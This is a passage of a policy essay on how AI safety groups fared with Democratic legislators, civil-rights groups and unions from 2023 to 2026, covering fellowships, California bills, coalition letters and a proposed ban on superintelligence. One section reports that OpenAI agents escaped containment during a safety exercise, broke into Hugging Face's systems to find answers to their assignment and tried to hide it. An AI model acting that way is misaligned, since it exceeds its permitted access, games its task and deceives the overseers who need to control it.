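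Allam and her supporters objected to a company's money, not to the idea that AI is dangerous, and they wanted tougher limits on the industry than Foushee did. The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) counted Jobs and Democracy PAC among "pro-AI groups", although the PAC exists to support candidates who favour regulation. Voters who worried about electricity bills and jobs had little reason to care which AI company wanted stricter safety rules.

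Foushee won by about 1,200 votes, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*, and Allam said that the AI lobby had "bought" the race. The voting pattern doesn't settle whether the lobby's money helped Foushee. She was far ahead among people who voted early or by post, some of them before the advertisements began, while Allam led among those who voted in person in the county where the data centre is planned. The money may have driven late voters away from Foushee, but they also had the war in Iran on their minds, and she might have lost more of them without the advertisements.

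Some progressives prefer safety-linked money to money that opposes regulation. Colin McGlynn, who advises the campaign group Demand Progress Action on AI, told The New Republic that he would rather none of these super PACs existed, but since they do, he was glad some of the money was on the side of regulation. The advertisements also did not isolate Foushee from others on the left. In August she and Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to prevent mass unemployment from AI.

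## Did the criticism cost safety groups support in Democratic offices?

Members of Congress can help a safety group without taking its donors' money, by hosting a fellow whose salary a foundation pays, asking an advocate to testify, or supporting a bill the group wants. Democratic offices have faced all these choices since 2023, often soon after critics attacked effective altruism in the press.

### The fellows

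In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which investigated a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had effectively created Horizon the year before and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. More than a dozen fellows were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work in government offices.

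The fellows' hosts included Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal and Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The Republican-controlled House Science Committee and the Democratic-controlled Senate Commerce Committee had also taken fellows. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, and the senator had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI.

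Politico's sources objected to the idea, the organisation and the donor. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He also expected Congress to give AI one burst of attention and then move on, which would make the distraction argument much stronger. Deborah Raji said that licences would entrench the few companies able to obtain them. Tim Stretton, who worked on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

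Stretton's objection holds even if AI could cause extinction. Open Philanthropy, whose main funder had invested in Anthropic, had views on AI law and had given money to OpenAI. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. But in August 2022 Open Philanthropy had written that it would consider candidates who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that it valued ideological diversity.

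The Democratic offices defended the arrangement. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions and put consumers before industry, and Heinrich's said senior staff supervised the fellow. The Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. But offices usually defend their staff to reporters, so their later conduct is better evidence.

Congressional offices continued to take Horizon fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon claimed in a recruiting advertisement that all its former fellows had gone on to full-time policy or public service jobs or graduate programmes. TechCongress (2026), which runs a similar programme, published a photograph of its own fellows with Horizon's at an event on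 Capitol Hill that January.

Democrats ran three of the six congressional offices and committees that Politico named, and had 40% of the placements in the *Examiner*'s count. Three more Democratic placements would have made the *Examiner*'s numbers equal, and a gap that small is not evidence of a boycott. Some offices may have chosen a fellow from another programme after reading the Politico report, which would leave no public record.

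Offices also had a practical reason to overlook the criticism. Politico reported that both supporters and critics of the network thought it had grown because Congress had so few staff who understood technology. An office that turned down one of the network's experts would lose free help, and other sources of expertise had interests too. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a separate group of AI fellows.

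### Cory Booker's remark

The most direct report of hostility in Democratic offices concerns race and class. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* says that effective altruists' "generally white and privileged backgrounds" had caused suspicion in Washington, particularly among Black legislators worried about AI's effects on marginalised communities. It quotes Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, as saying that he did not want to stereotype "tech bros" but that "this is not an area that often selects for diversity of America".

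Booker was talking about the technology world in general, and Politico applied his words to effective altruists. But in September 2023 he attended a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights by groups from the other camp, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League. Neither the remark nor the briefing shows that he turned a safety group away. A safety group could also address an objection to its advocates more easily than an objection to its ideas, because it can send a different person.

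### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on AI between September and December 2023, which he called AI Insight Forums. Only one, titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", was about extinction. Five mostly covered topics closer to present harms: work, high-impact uses such as health care and policing, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright and transparency. The other three were an opening session and meetings on innovation and national security.

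Schumer also invited both camps to the same forums. Raji attended the opening forum alongside the heads of the largest technology companies. The speakers at the forum on doomsday scenarios included Yoshua Bengio and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute concerned mainly with present harms. By this measure, neither safety groups nor their critics had trouble getting in.

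A list of speakers is weak evidence of influence, since someone has to turn the discussion into policy. Photographs from the opening forum show at least two Horizon fellows from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, the senators helping Schumer write AI legislation. But the plan that Schumer and his colleagues published in May 2024 most prominently called for $32 billion a year in research spending. AI-ethics researchers complained that it neglected present harms, and it also lacked the licensing scheme that many safety advocates wanted.

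Fidutam, a civil society group with over 1,500 members, criticized effective altruism but still worked with people in AI safety. In its *AI Insight Forum Statement*, it told senators that effective altruists' focus on existential risk diverts support from groups working on algorithmic injustice. It also accused the movement of failing to distance itself from leading figures with ties to racism. Yet Fidutam consulted the Future of Life Institute about long-term safeguards and had put students from the Stanford AI Alignment group, who work on AI safety, on its task force. It asked Congress to reject the "false choice" between near-term and long-term risks.

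### Harris in London

Vice President Kamala Harris took up the same theme on 1 November 2023, in a speech at the American embassy in London on the day the Bletchley Park summit opened. She began with cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which people call existential because they could endanger humanity, and said these threats "without question, are profound". She then described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She said governments should address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

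Harris, the second most senior Democrat in the country, was making the AI-ethics researchers' argument. She rejected ranking extinction above everything else, but she accepted that extinction could happen and did not criticise any organisation or donor. Safety groups could fairly complain that she had stretched the word "existential". Losing health insurance may kill one man, but an existential risk usually means a risk of a catastrophe that would leave nobody to put things right afterwards.

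Safety groups lost little else. In the same speech, Harris announced the United States AI Safety Institute, a federal body that would test advanced models, which was close to what safety groups had been asking for. She also announced the ten foundations' $200 million pledge for AI in the public interest. It is also unclear whether the criticism of longtermism had changed her position. President Biden's executive order, issued two days earlier, had already covered discrimination and fraud alongside dangerous capabilities, so she may just have been explaining the administration's policy.

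### The letter about RAND

The new institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was reportedly planning to work with RAND, a large think tank. On 14 December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties complained in a letter to NIST's director. They included the Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California. They asked how NIST would choose outside groups to receive research money and whether it would hold an open competition. They wrote that findings in AI safety research are "often self-referential" and don't benefit from outside experts' criticism.

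RAND had given legislators reason to be wary. Politico's investigation found that in the spring of 2023 RAND received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, which its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. That September, Matheny joined a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. In April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott had circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said about 40 congressional staffers had seen it. RAND said the plan was not yet final and that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

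The letter is weak evidence of a specifically progressive objection. The committee objected to an organisation's methods and to a federal agency's lack of openness. The term "self-referential" resembles AI-ethics researchers' criticism of a field whose members fund and cite one another, but Republicans also signed the letter, and a science committee would ask about peer review and fair competition whoever the money was for.

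The criticism also did not keep people from the safety movement out of the AI Safety Institute at NIST. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment because of his ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and founded a safety research centre that received money from Open Philanthropy. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, named him head of AI safety at the institute the following month. If the report is accurate, some civil servants objected to the ideology itself, and a Democratic appointee overruled them.

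### Lofgren and the Californian bill

In August 2024 Lofgren wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Several safety groups supported the bill, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. Lofgren complained that it dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" while "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs.

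The DAIR Institute could have written that list. It is a version of the distraction argument, though a weaker one than Buolamwini's, because a bill can leave out deepfakes without taking anything from people who want a law against them. California's legislature passed several measures on deepfakes in the same session. Lofgren also objected that the bill would have made companies follow safety standards that nobody had yet written, and that it could discourage developers from releasing models for others to use and modify. Adding a section on discrimination would not have answered either objection.

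Another possible explanation is that Lofgren represents much of San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and companies that employ her constituents opposed the bill. A member who wants to protect a local industry may well find it easier to say that a law overlooks discrimination than that it would burden companies such as Google. But her district cannot explain all the opposition from Californian Democrats. A week after her letter, seven others joined her in asking Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and some of them came from Los Angeles and Orange County.

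One of the seven was Ro Khanna, whose district also lies in Silicon Valley. He later joined 18 other Democrats in demanding that the heads of AI companies testify to Congress, in a letter that Rep. Greg Casar's office published. In September 2026 he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He took these positions although his constituents worked in the same industry as they had two years earlier. But a hearing is a much smaller burden on a local company than legal liability, so Khanna may have become more worried about AI without becoming more willing to support a bill like Wiener's.

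Ted Lieu, another Californian Democrat, showed no visible hostility to the movement and had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. But by the following spring, when he was co-chair of a House task force on AI, he did not think Congress had to restrict advanced models. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm", he said in Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. In the same report Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, who had spent months in talks with IBM and its allies, said that more legislators were questioning whether such models were really dangerous. Industry lobbying is a plausible cause of that change. Lieu wanted to know what a law would prevent, and attacks on longtermism have no bearing on that question.

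### A ban on superintelligence

Legislators got a concrete example in July 2026, when more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

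On 3 September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill in response. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, listed its main provisions:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules;
- a cabinet-level agency to watch for dangerous capabilities, supervise their removal and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence;
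- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- a policy of seeking agreements with other countries to stop superintelligence everywhere.

Sanders and Casar published the full proposal on 23 September. Roll Call reported that companies would have to submit plans to the agency before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions.

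The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed between the first summary and the launch. The summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would have outlawed AGI as well. The launch definition, as Common Dreams quoted it, covered only systems that exceed people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The earlier wording was closer to what Gebru and Torres want, which is for nobody to build AGI.

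In this bill, a progressive senator asks for more than some safety advocates will support. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. He credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary" and did not endorse the ban.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, which they did in November. The new majorities take over on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and Democratic committee chairs will then decide whether the bill gets a hearing.

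### Why they moved

The July incidents cannot explain why Sanders came to fear a catastrophe, because he had expressed that fear months earlier. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction of data centres. The first finding in their draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026), is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences". *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quoted the 2023 pause letter with approval and named Musk, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those behind it. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had told progressives to reject that letter, but three years later Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, two of the country's best-known progressives, used it as evidence for their bill.

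AI-ethics researchers noticed the change and did not understand it. In May 2026 a speaker on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast that Emily Bender hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna, complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour but focused mainly on "doomerism", and asked, "What went wrong?" Nathalie Maréchal, who described herself as well connected in Washington's policy circles, said she had asked around and found nobody who knew. She said Sanders had at some point become convinced that the doomers were right.

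It is less clear how Casar came to support a ban on superintelligence. In February he was worried about mass surveillance and about machines making decisions to kill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *'Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act'* records his anger at reports that the Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on such uses. By 12 August, Semafor reported, he was promoting the ban alongside a tax on AI to pay for a jobs programme. The Hugging Face attack came between those dates. Zvi Mowshowitz says on thezvi that Casar was also persuaded by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that the book prepared him to react to the attack. Mowshowitz doesn't quote Casar on this and is pleased by the conversion, so his account needs some caution.

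Casar himself cites events and the companies' own statements. He said that there was news every few days of AI companies admitting that their models had "escaped human control or defied human orders" (Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*). At a Politico conference, he argued that if Sam Altman and Dario Amodei sign statements comparing AI to nuclear weapons, the country should have a federal agency for AI, as it did for those weapons (MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*). Casar treats such statements as admissions, while Altman's critics on the left consider them advertising.

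Sanders and Casar announced their bill before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his resignation cannot have prompted the bill, but it did lead others to join them in calling for regulation. That week, Common Dreams was still describing their campaign as "relatively lonely". Two days after Coxon's post, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his warning had reached 142 million views on X and had moved "countless members of Congress" to call for regulation.

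The public had favoured regulation well before July. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, according to Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'*. Casar cites a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and 25% opposed it (WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026)). Voters gave the subject more thought in 2026. The pollster David Shor said its importance to them rose as much in the week of Coxon's resignation as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Casar told Politico, "I smell blood in the water", according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*.

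The best example of the change is Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat. At a private session on AI for members of Congress earlier in 2026, during the war with Iran, she raised the Trump administration's use of AI in the war, the technology's energy use and its effect on the climate, according to an account that Rep. Min's office posted. By November she was saying that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). She took up existential risk without anyone having to persuade her that her earlier concerns were unimportant.

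### The conclusion or the groups?

Sanders and Casar might have accepted the safety groups' conclusion while keeping their distance from the groups themselves, as their language suggests. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders said that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future, and that the choice belongs to people in America and throughout the world. He argues that a few rich men are risking everyone else's lives when nobody voted for it, and he makes no calculation about future lives.

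AI-ethics researchers have said much the same about concentrated power since 2021. Casar also links superintelligence to their other concerns, listing "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction". He won't rely on auditors paid by the companies, and he wants the chief executives to testify under oath. When Amodei later proposed a law to slow AI development, Casar answered that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

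However, the evidence does not show them avoiding the groups. Both spoke in September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) also lists Blumenthal among the scheduled speakers, three years after Politico reported on the Horizon fellow in his office. Casar's attacks on political donors target Leading the Future, which he predicted would become "as toxic as AIPAC". He also introduced his jobs bill with Valerie Foushee, even though Jobs and Democracy PAC had helped her.

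Soares told *New York* magazine's Intelligencer, as quoted by thezvi, that he used to fight for legislators' attention. In September 2026 he went to Washington to meet one representative, but more kept coming into the room until about six were "frantically asking a bunch of questions", such as how much time was left. Soares co-wrote the most alarming popular book on AI risk and works for an institute that Thiel once funded. If members had been avoiding him because of the TESCREAL critique, they stopped even though the critics hadn't retracted it. A simpler explanation is that members hadn't previously thought AI was urgent.

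None of these cases shows an office turning away a safety group and then backing the same measure from someone else. Sanders and Casar adopted one of the movement's most radical demands, gave their own reasons for it, and promoted it at a safety group's event. Their support for the demand doesn't amount to approval of effective altruism, which neither needed to mention.

The argument continues on the left outside Congress. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Leigh Phillips describes a widespread view that alarm about AI's dangers is "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies that sell it. Phillips wants unions and the state to confront the dangers together, without dismissing whistleblowers as tech bros. Democratic staff also read these arguments, and they decide much of what reaches a member's desk.

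### What staff think

The public record covers members much more fully than staff, whose views appear mainly in press interviews. Anecdotes can't show how common a view is. The NIST report, if its sources were truthful, shows that hostility to effective altruism existed in at least one federal agency, but not how many people shared it. Reporters also look for conflict, so they have little reason to quote staff who have no opinion about longtermism. Sources may have their own motives, such as wanting a different candidate to get the job.

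Advocates' accounts have the opposite bias. Soares can count the members who came to his meeting, but he can't know why others never replied.

A survey could separate these causes if it described the same proposal, independent testing of advanced models, to every Democratic staffer and varied only the sponsor. Each staffer would be randomly told that the proposal came from a union, a non-profit that Dustin Moskovitz funds, or a non-profit with no named donor. If support were lowest for the Moskovitz version, the gap between it and the version with no named donor would show how much support was lost by naming him. If all three groups disliked the proposal equally, the objection would be to the proposal itself. Staff would have to answer anonymously, and it would be difficult to get enough of them to take part because their offices receive hundreds of requests a week.

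## Did civil-rights groups and unions refuse to work with safety groups?

Civil-rights organisations and unions often put their opinions on record, which congressional staff rarely do. They sign joint letters, sponsor state bills and endorse statements of principle, and anyone can look up who signed beside them. These lists show which organisations were willing to appear in public with a safety group, and for what purpose, though a missing name proves little.

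### Two bills in California

In 2024 at least one progressive group sponsored a bill with a safety group. The bill was SB 1047, on catastrophic risks, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis written for legislators, lists three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help to draft a bill and lobby for it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the non-profit that had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Another was Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The third was Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began in 2020 by campaigning against algorithms in bail decisions and is now called Encode.

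The bill did little to address present harms. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have stopped developers of the most expensive models from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It would also have required them to assess risks and undergo outside audits. Zoe Lofgren objected to the bill's emphasis on catastrophic risks over present harms.

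Unions supported SB 1047 anyway. The Senate committee listed labour organisations among the bill's backers, and The Verge's report on its Hollywood supporters names two of them, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. The Latino Community Foundation also supported it. Newsom had just signed two bills protecting performers from digital copies, so the actors already had the protections they most wanted. Many SAG-AFTRA members still signed a celebrity letter telling him that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone".

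SEIU and SAG-AFTRA campaigned for the bill knowing that one of its sponsors was a group devoted to extinction risk. They did so less than two years after FTX collapsed, when criticism of longtermism was widespread. Even if they backed the bill partly to stay on good terms with its author, they did not refuse to work with safety groups.

Senator Scott Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0 and became law that autumn. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was replaced by another safety group, the Secure AI Project, so the change doesn't suggest that the partners wanted to drop safety groups. The Assembly committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the supporters as a large coalition of "civil society, labor, AI safety groups" and Anthropic. They included TechEquity Action, which works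 on technology and inequality, and Oakland Privacy, a local group opposed to surveillance, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*.

SB 53 was also much easier to support. It mainly requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Legislators dropped the requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The broad support therefore doesn't prove that unions and safety groups had grown closer since 2024.

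Both bills also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and community groups access to hardware that only large companies can afford. SB 53 reserves three of the 14 seats on the body planning it for labour organisations, and three more for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar representatives. A group that cared about economic power but thought extinction far-fetched could still have wanted CalCompute. The list of supporters doesn't show how many would have backed the rest of the law without it.

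### The letter against a ban on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The clause threatened laws on discrimination, deepfakes and children's chatbots, as well as any state action on catastrophic risk. On 19 May the campaign group Demand Progress sent Congress *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a protest signed by 142 organisations.

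| Kind of organisation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Civil-rights groups, including those for women, disabled people and immigrants | 23 | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Southern Poverty Law Center, UnidosUS |
| Unions, union branches and labour councils | 17 | SEIU, American Federation of Teachers, National Nurses United |
| Consumer groups | 7 | Public Citizen, Consumer Federation of America |
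| Safety groups, generously defined | 2 | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation |

The other signatories were mostly arts bodies, environmental campaigns, think tanks, and organisations concerned with privacy, children or workers. Sorting them takes some judgement, and a narrower definition of civil rights would give a number below 23. National Nurses United appears twice, once with its Californian affiliate.

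Data & Society and Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute also signed. Their fellow signatories included Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, later co-founded the Anthropic-funded Public First Action.

However, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation both work on a wide range of AI policy. If only organisations that work mainly on preventing catastrophe count as safety groups, there might be none on the list. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI are not on it. Demand Progress may not have asked them, or they may have had other plans. Civil-rights groups were therefore willing to appear alongside the safety groups most like themselves, but we can't tell from the list how they would have reacted to the rest.

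The signatories opened with hiring, housing, health care, policing and financial services, then turned to chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors, biased medical decisions and deepfakes of women and girls. They mentioned catastrophic risks late, in a sentence that began with algorithms setting rents and ended with cyberattacks on infrastructure and "the production of biological weapons". A safety group that signed accepted that its concerns would be secondary. According to Truthout's *“Dangerous Giveaway to Big Tech CEOs” Included in GOP’s Draft Budget Bill*, the signatories admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the bill but said they were united on this one.

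Demand Progress also worked with Encode and the Tech Oversight Project on a campaign to track senators' votes and mobilise their constituents. Such a campaign takes staff and planning, so it is closer cooperation than signing a letter. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In a statement that day, Demand Progress (2025) said its campaigns had prompted more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about AI policy. The coalition was not solely responsible for the result, because Republican-led states also objected to losing their powers.

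### Four names

The Leadership Conference is a coalition of national civil-rights organisations, and its signature mattered. Three other prominent groups did not sign the May letter: the NAACP, the oldest major Black civil-rights organisation; Color of Change, which campaigns online for racial justice; and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

The absence of the NAACP and Color of Change means very little, because both signed a separate letter, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). In that letter, which the Leadership Conference led on 12 June, more than 50 civil-rights organisations asked senators to drop the moratorium. They warned of "severely damaging unintended consequences" and said that it would end the debates under way in the states.

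The two organisations may have preferred a letter that put civil rights first, and they may also have wanted to avoid some of Demand Progress's signatories. But the Leadership Conference and Public Citizen each signed both letters within a month, so they were evidently willing to sign alongside Encode.

The ACLU's absence from the May letter is not evidence that it avoids safety groups, because it has its own lobbyists and can reach Congress without joining a coalition.

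### Two rival programmes

Both camps have since written their own programmes. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan, days before President Trump published his own AI plan. The signatories included the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Writers Guild of America East. The institute's co-directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, complained that Trump's plan would advance "AI that's used on us, not by us".

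ConsumerAffairs' *2025 Internet News* (2025) lists their demands as good jobs and protection for workers, accountability, clean energy, strong public institutions and relief from monopolies. They also asked for limits on AI in immigration enforcement, schools and workplaces. Cathy Kennedy, the president of National Nurses United, said nurses supported AI that improved care but not AI that "turns patients into guinea pigs". A safety group could have agreed with all the listed demands, but none of them concerns superintelligence or a loss of human control, which are such groups' main concern.

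The Future of Life Institute published its programme in March 2026. Two months earlier, it had brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an extract from The Verge, describes union representatives sitting beside church leaders and conservative academics, and progressives who had once tried to draft Bernie Sanders for president in the same room as Trump supporters.

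The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. Its supporters want to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. They also want off-switches, limits on monopolies, labels on AI-generated content, legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties, including prison, for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. Some of the principles are hard to oppose. In polling reported by the Future of Life Institute (2026), 83% of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI.

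More than 200 organisations had endorsed the declaration by May 2026, but the total means little because the institute invites anyone to sign. The list includes a German network that researches extraterrestrial intelligence and a business called Travel By Crystal. The endorsements that matter are from organisations that answer to members and have a reputation to lose.

Three of these are labour bodies: the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the country's main federation of unions. Two consumer organisations, Public Citizen and Ralph Nader's Center for Study of Responsive Law, also endorsed the declaration. So did at least 20 safety groups, including student societies and two groups that campaign against the race to superintelligence, PauseAI and ControlAI. Effective Altruism Estonia is also on the list.

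None of the 23 civil-rights groups that signed the 2025 letter is among the endorsing organisations, and neither are the NAACP, the ACLU or Color of Change. Of all the absences in the lists, this one most strongly suggests a refusal to work with safety groups, because it covers the whole field and the organiser was a leading safety group.

It still has at least three explanations unrelated to longtermism. First, none of the 33 principles is about discrimination or bias, the subject on which civil-rights groups do most of their AI work. The principles on shared prosperity and on democratic consent to changes in work did give unions a reason to sign. Second, civil-rights groups may not want to be listed beside some of the individual endorsers, who include Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Third, the institute chose whom to invite to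 New Orleans, and groups that had no part in drafting a document are less likely to endorse it.

SEIU's record is also evidence against reading the list as a boycott. The union isn't listed as an endorser of the declaration, but it had supported SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored, so it probably wasn't refusing in general to be associated with people who worry about extinction.

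Some well-known critics did sign. Meredith Whittaker, who had dismissed talk of extinction as a "ghost story", endorsed a document that would prohibit superintelligence for now. She may have signed for its principles on privacy and concentrated power, not because she had come to fear extinction, but she was still willing to join the institute behind the pause letter in supporting it. Globaia, the organisation that publishes the online companion to Gebru and Torres's paper, endorsed it too. The preamble may have helped, since it condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which is close to what Gebru and Torres say about transhumanists.

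### What the unions want

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington for an audience of nearly 300. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, who head three important labour organisations, all spoke there and must have known that the institute was the host.

Weingarten said beforehand that she was taking part because she wanted elected officials to make "safety as important as innovation", according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Her example of a good solution was an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training and gives teachers more information about how the technology works. AI-ethics researchers would recognise this as safety, though an engineer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would be unlikely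 to call it that.

Shuler's priorities are similar. "It is a right now issue," she said in an April speech reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). She described software that tracks workers' movements and penalises them for time away from a task. In one case, she said, an automated system told a worker who felt ill to continue or risk losing the job, and the worker died. In a survey conducted for the AFL-CIO, 95% of more than 1,200 workers said that a person, not a machine, should decide on hiring, firing and pay.

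The federation, which represents nearly 15 million workers, has therefore lent its name to safety groups without adopting their main worry. Some of their demands also conflict with its interests, because construction unions build data centres. Members debated the issue at the AFL-CIO's convention. When Semafor's reporter suggested afterwards that Shuler would not support a moratorium on data centres, she answered "No" (Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*). She wants companies to pay their fair share for water and electricity and to use union labour.

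That puts her at odds with Sanders, who had proposed such a moratorium in March, although the two appeared together at a press conference on AI a month later. There she called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", according to Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*. A pause in training advanced models might divide the unions in the same way, because fewer new models would eventually mean fewer new data centres.

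The unions' own funding makes it unlikely that they turned safety groups away because of the groups' donors. The American Federation of Teachers received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Futurism. A union that accepts money directly from AI companies would find it hard to justify rejecting a safety group because one of the group's donors owns shares in those companies. Some union members may feel differently. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that rank-and-file workers have pushed back against union leaders who embrace the technology. A safety group that wants to halt AI development might have something to offer these workers.

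### Blocking a law and writing one

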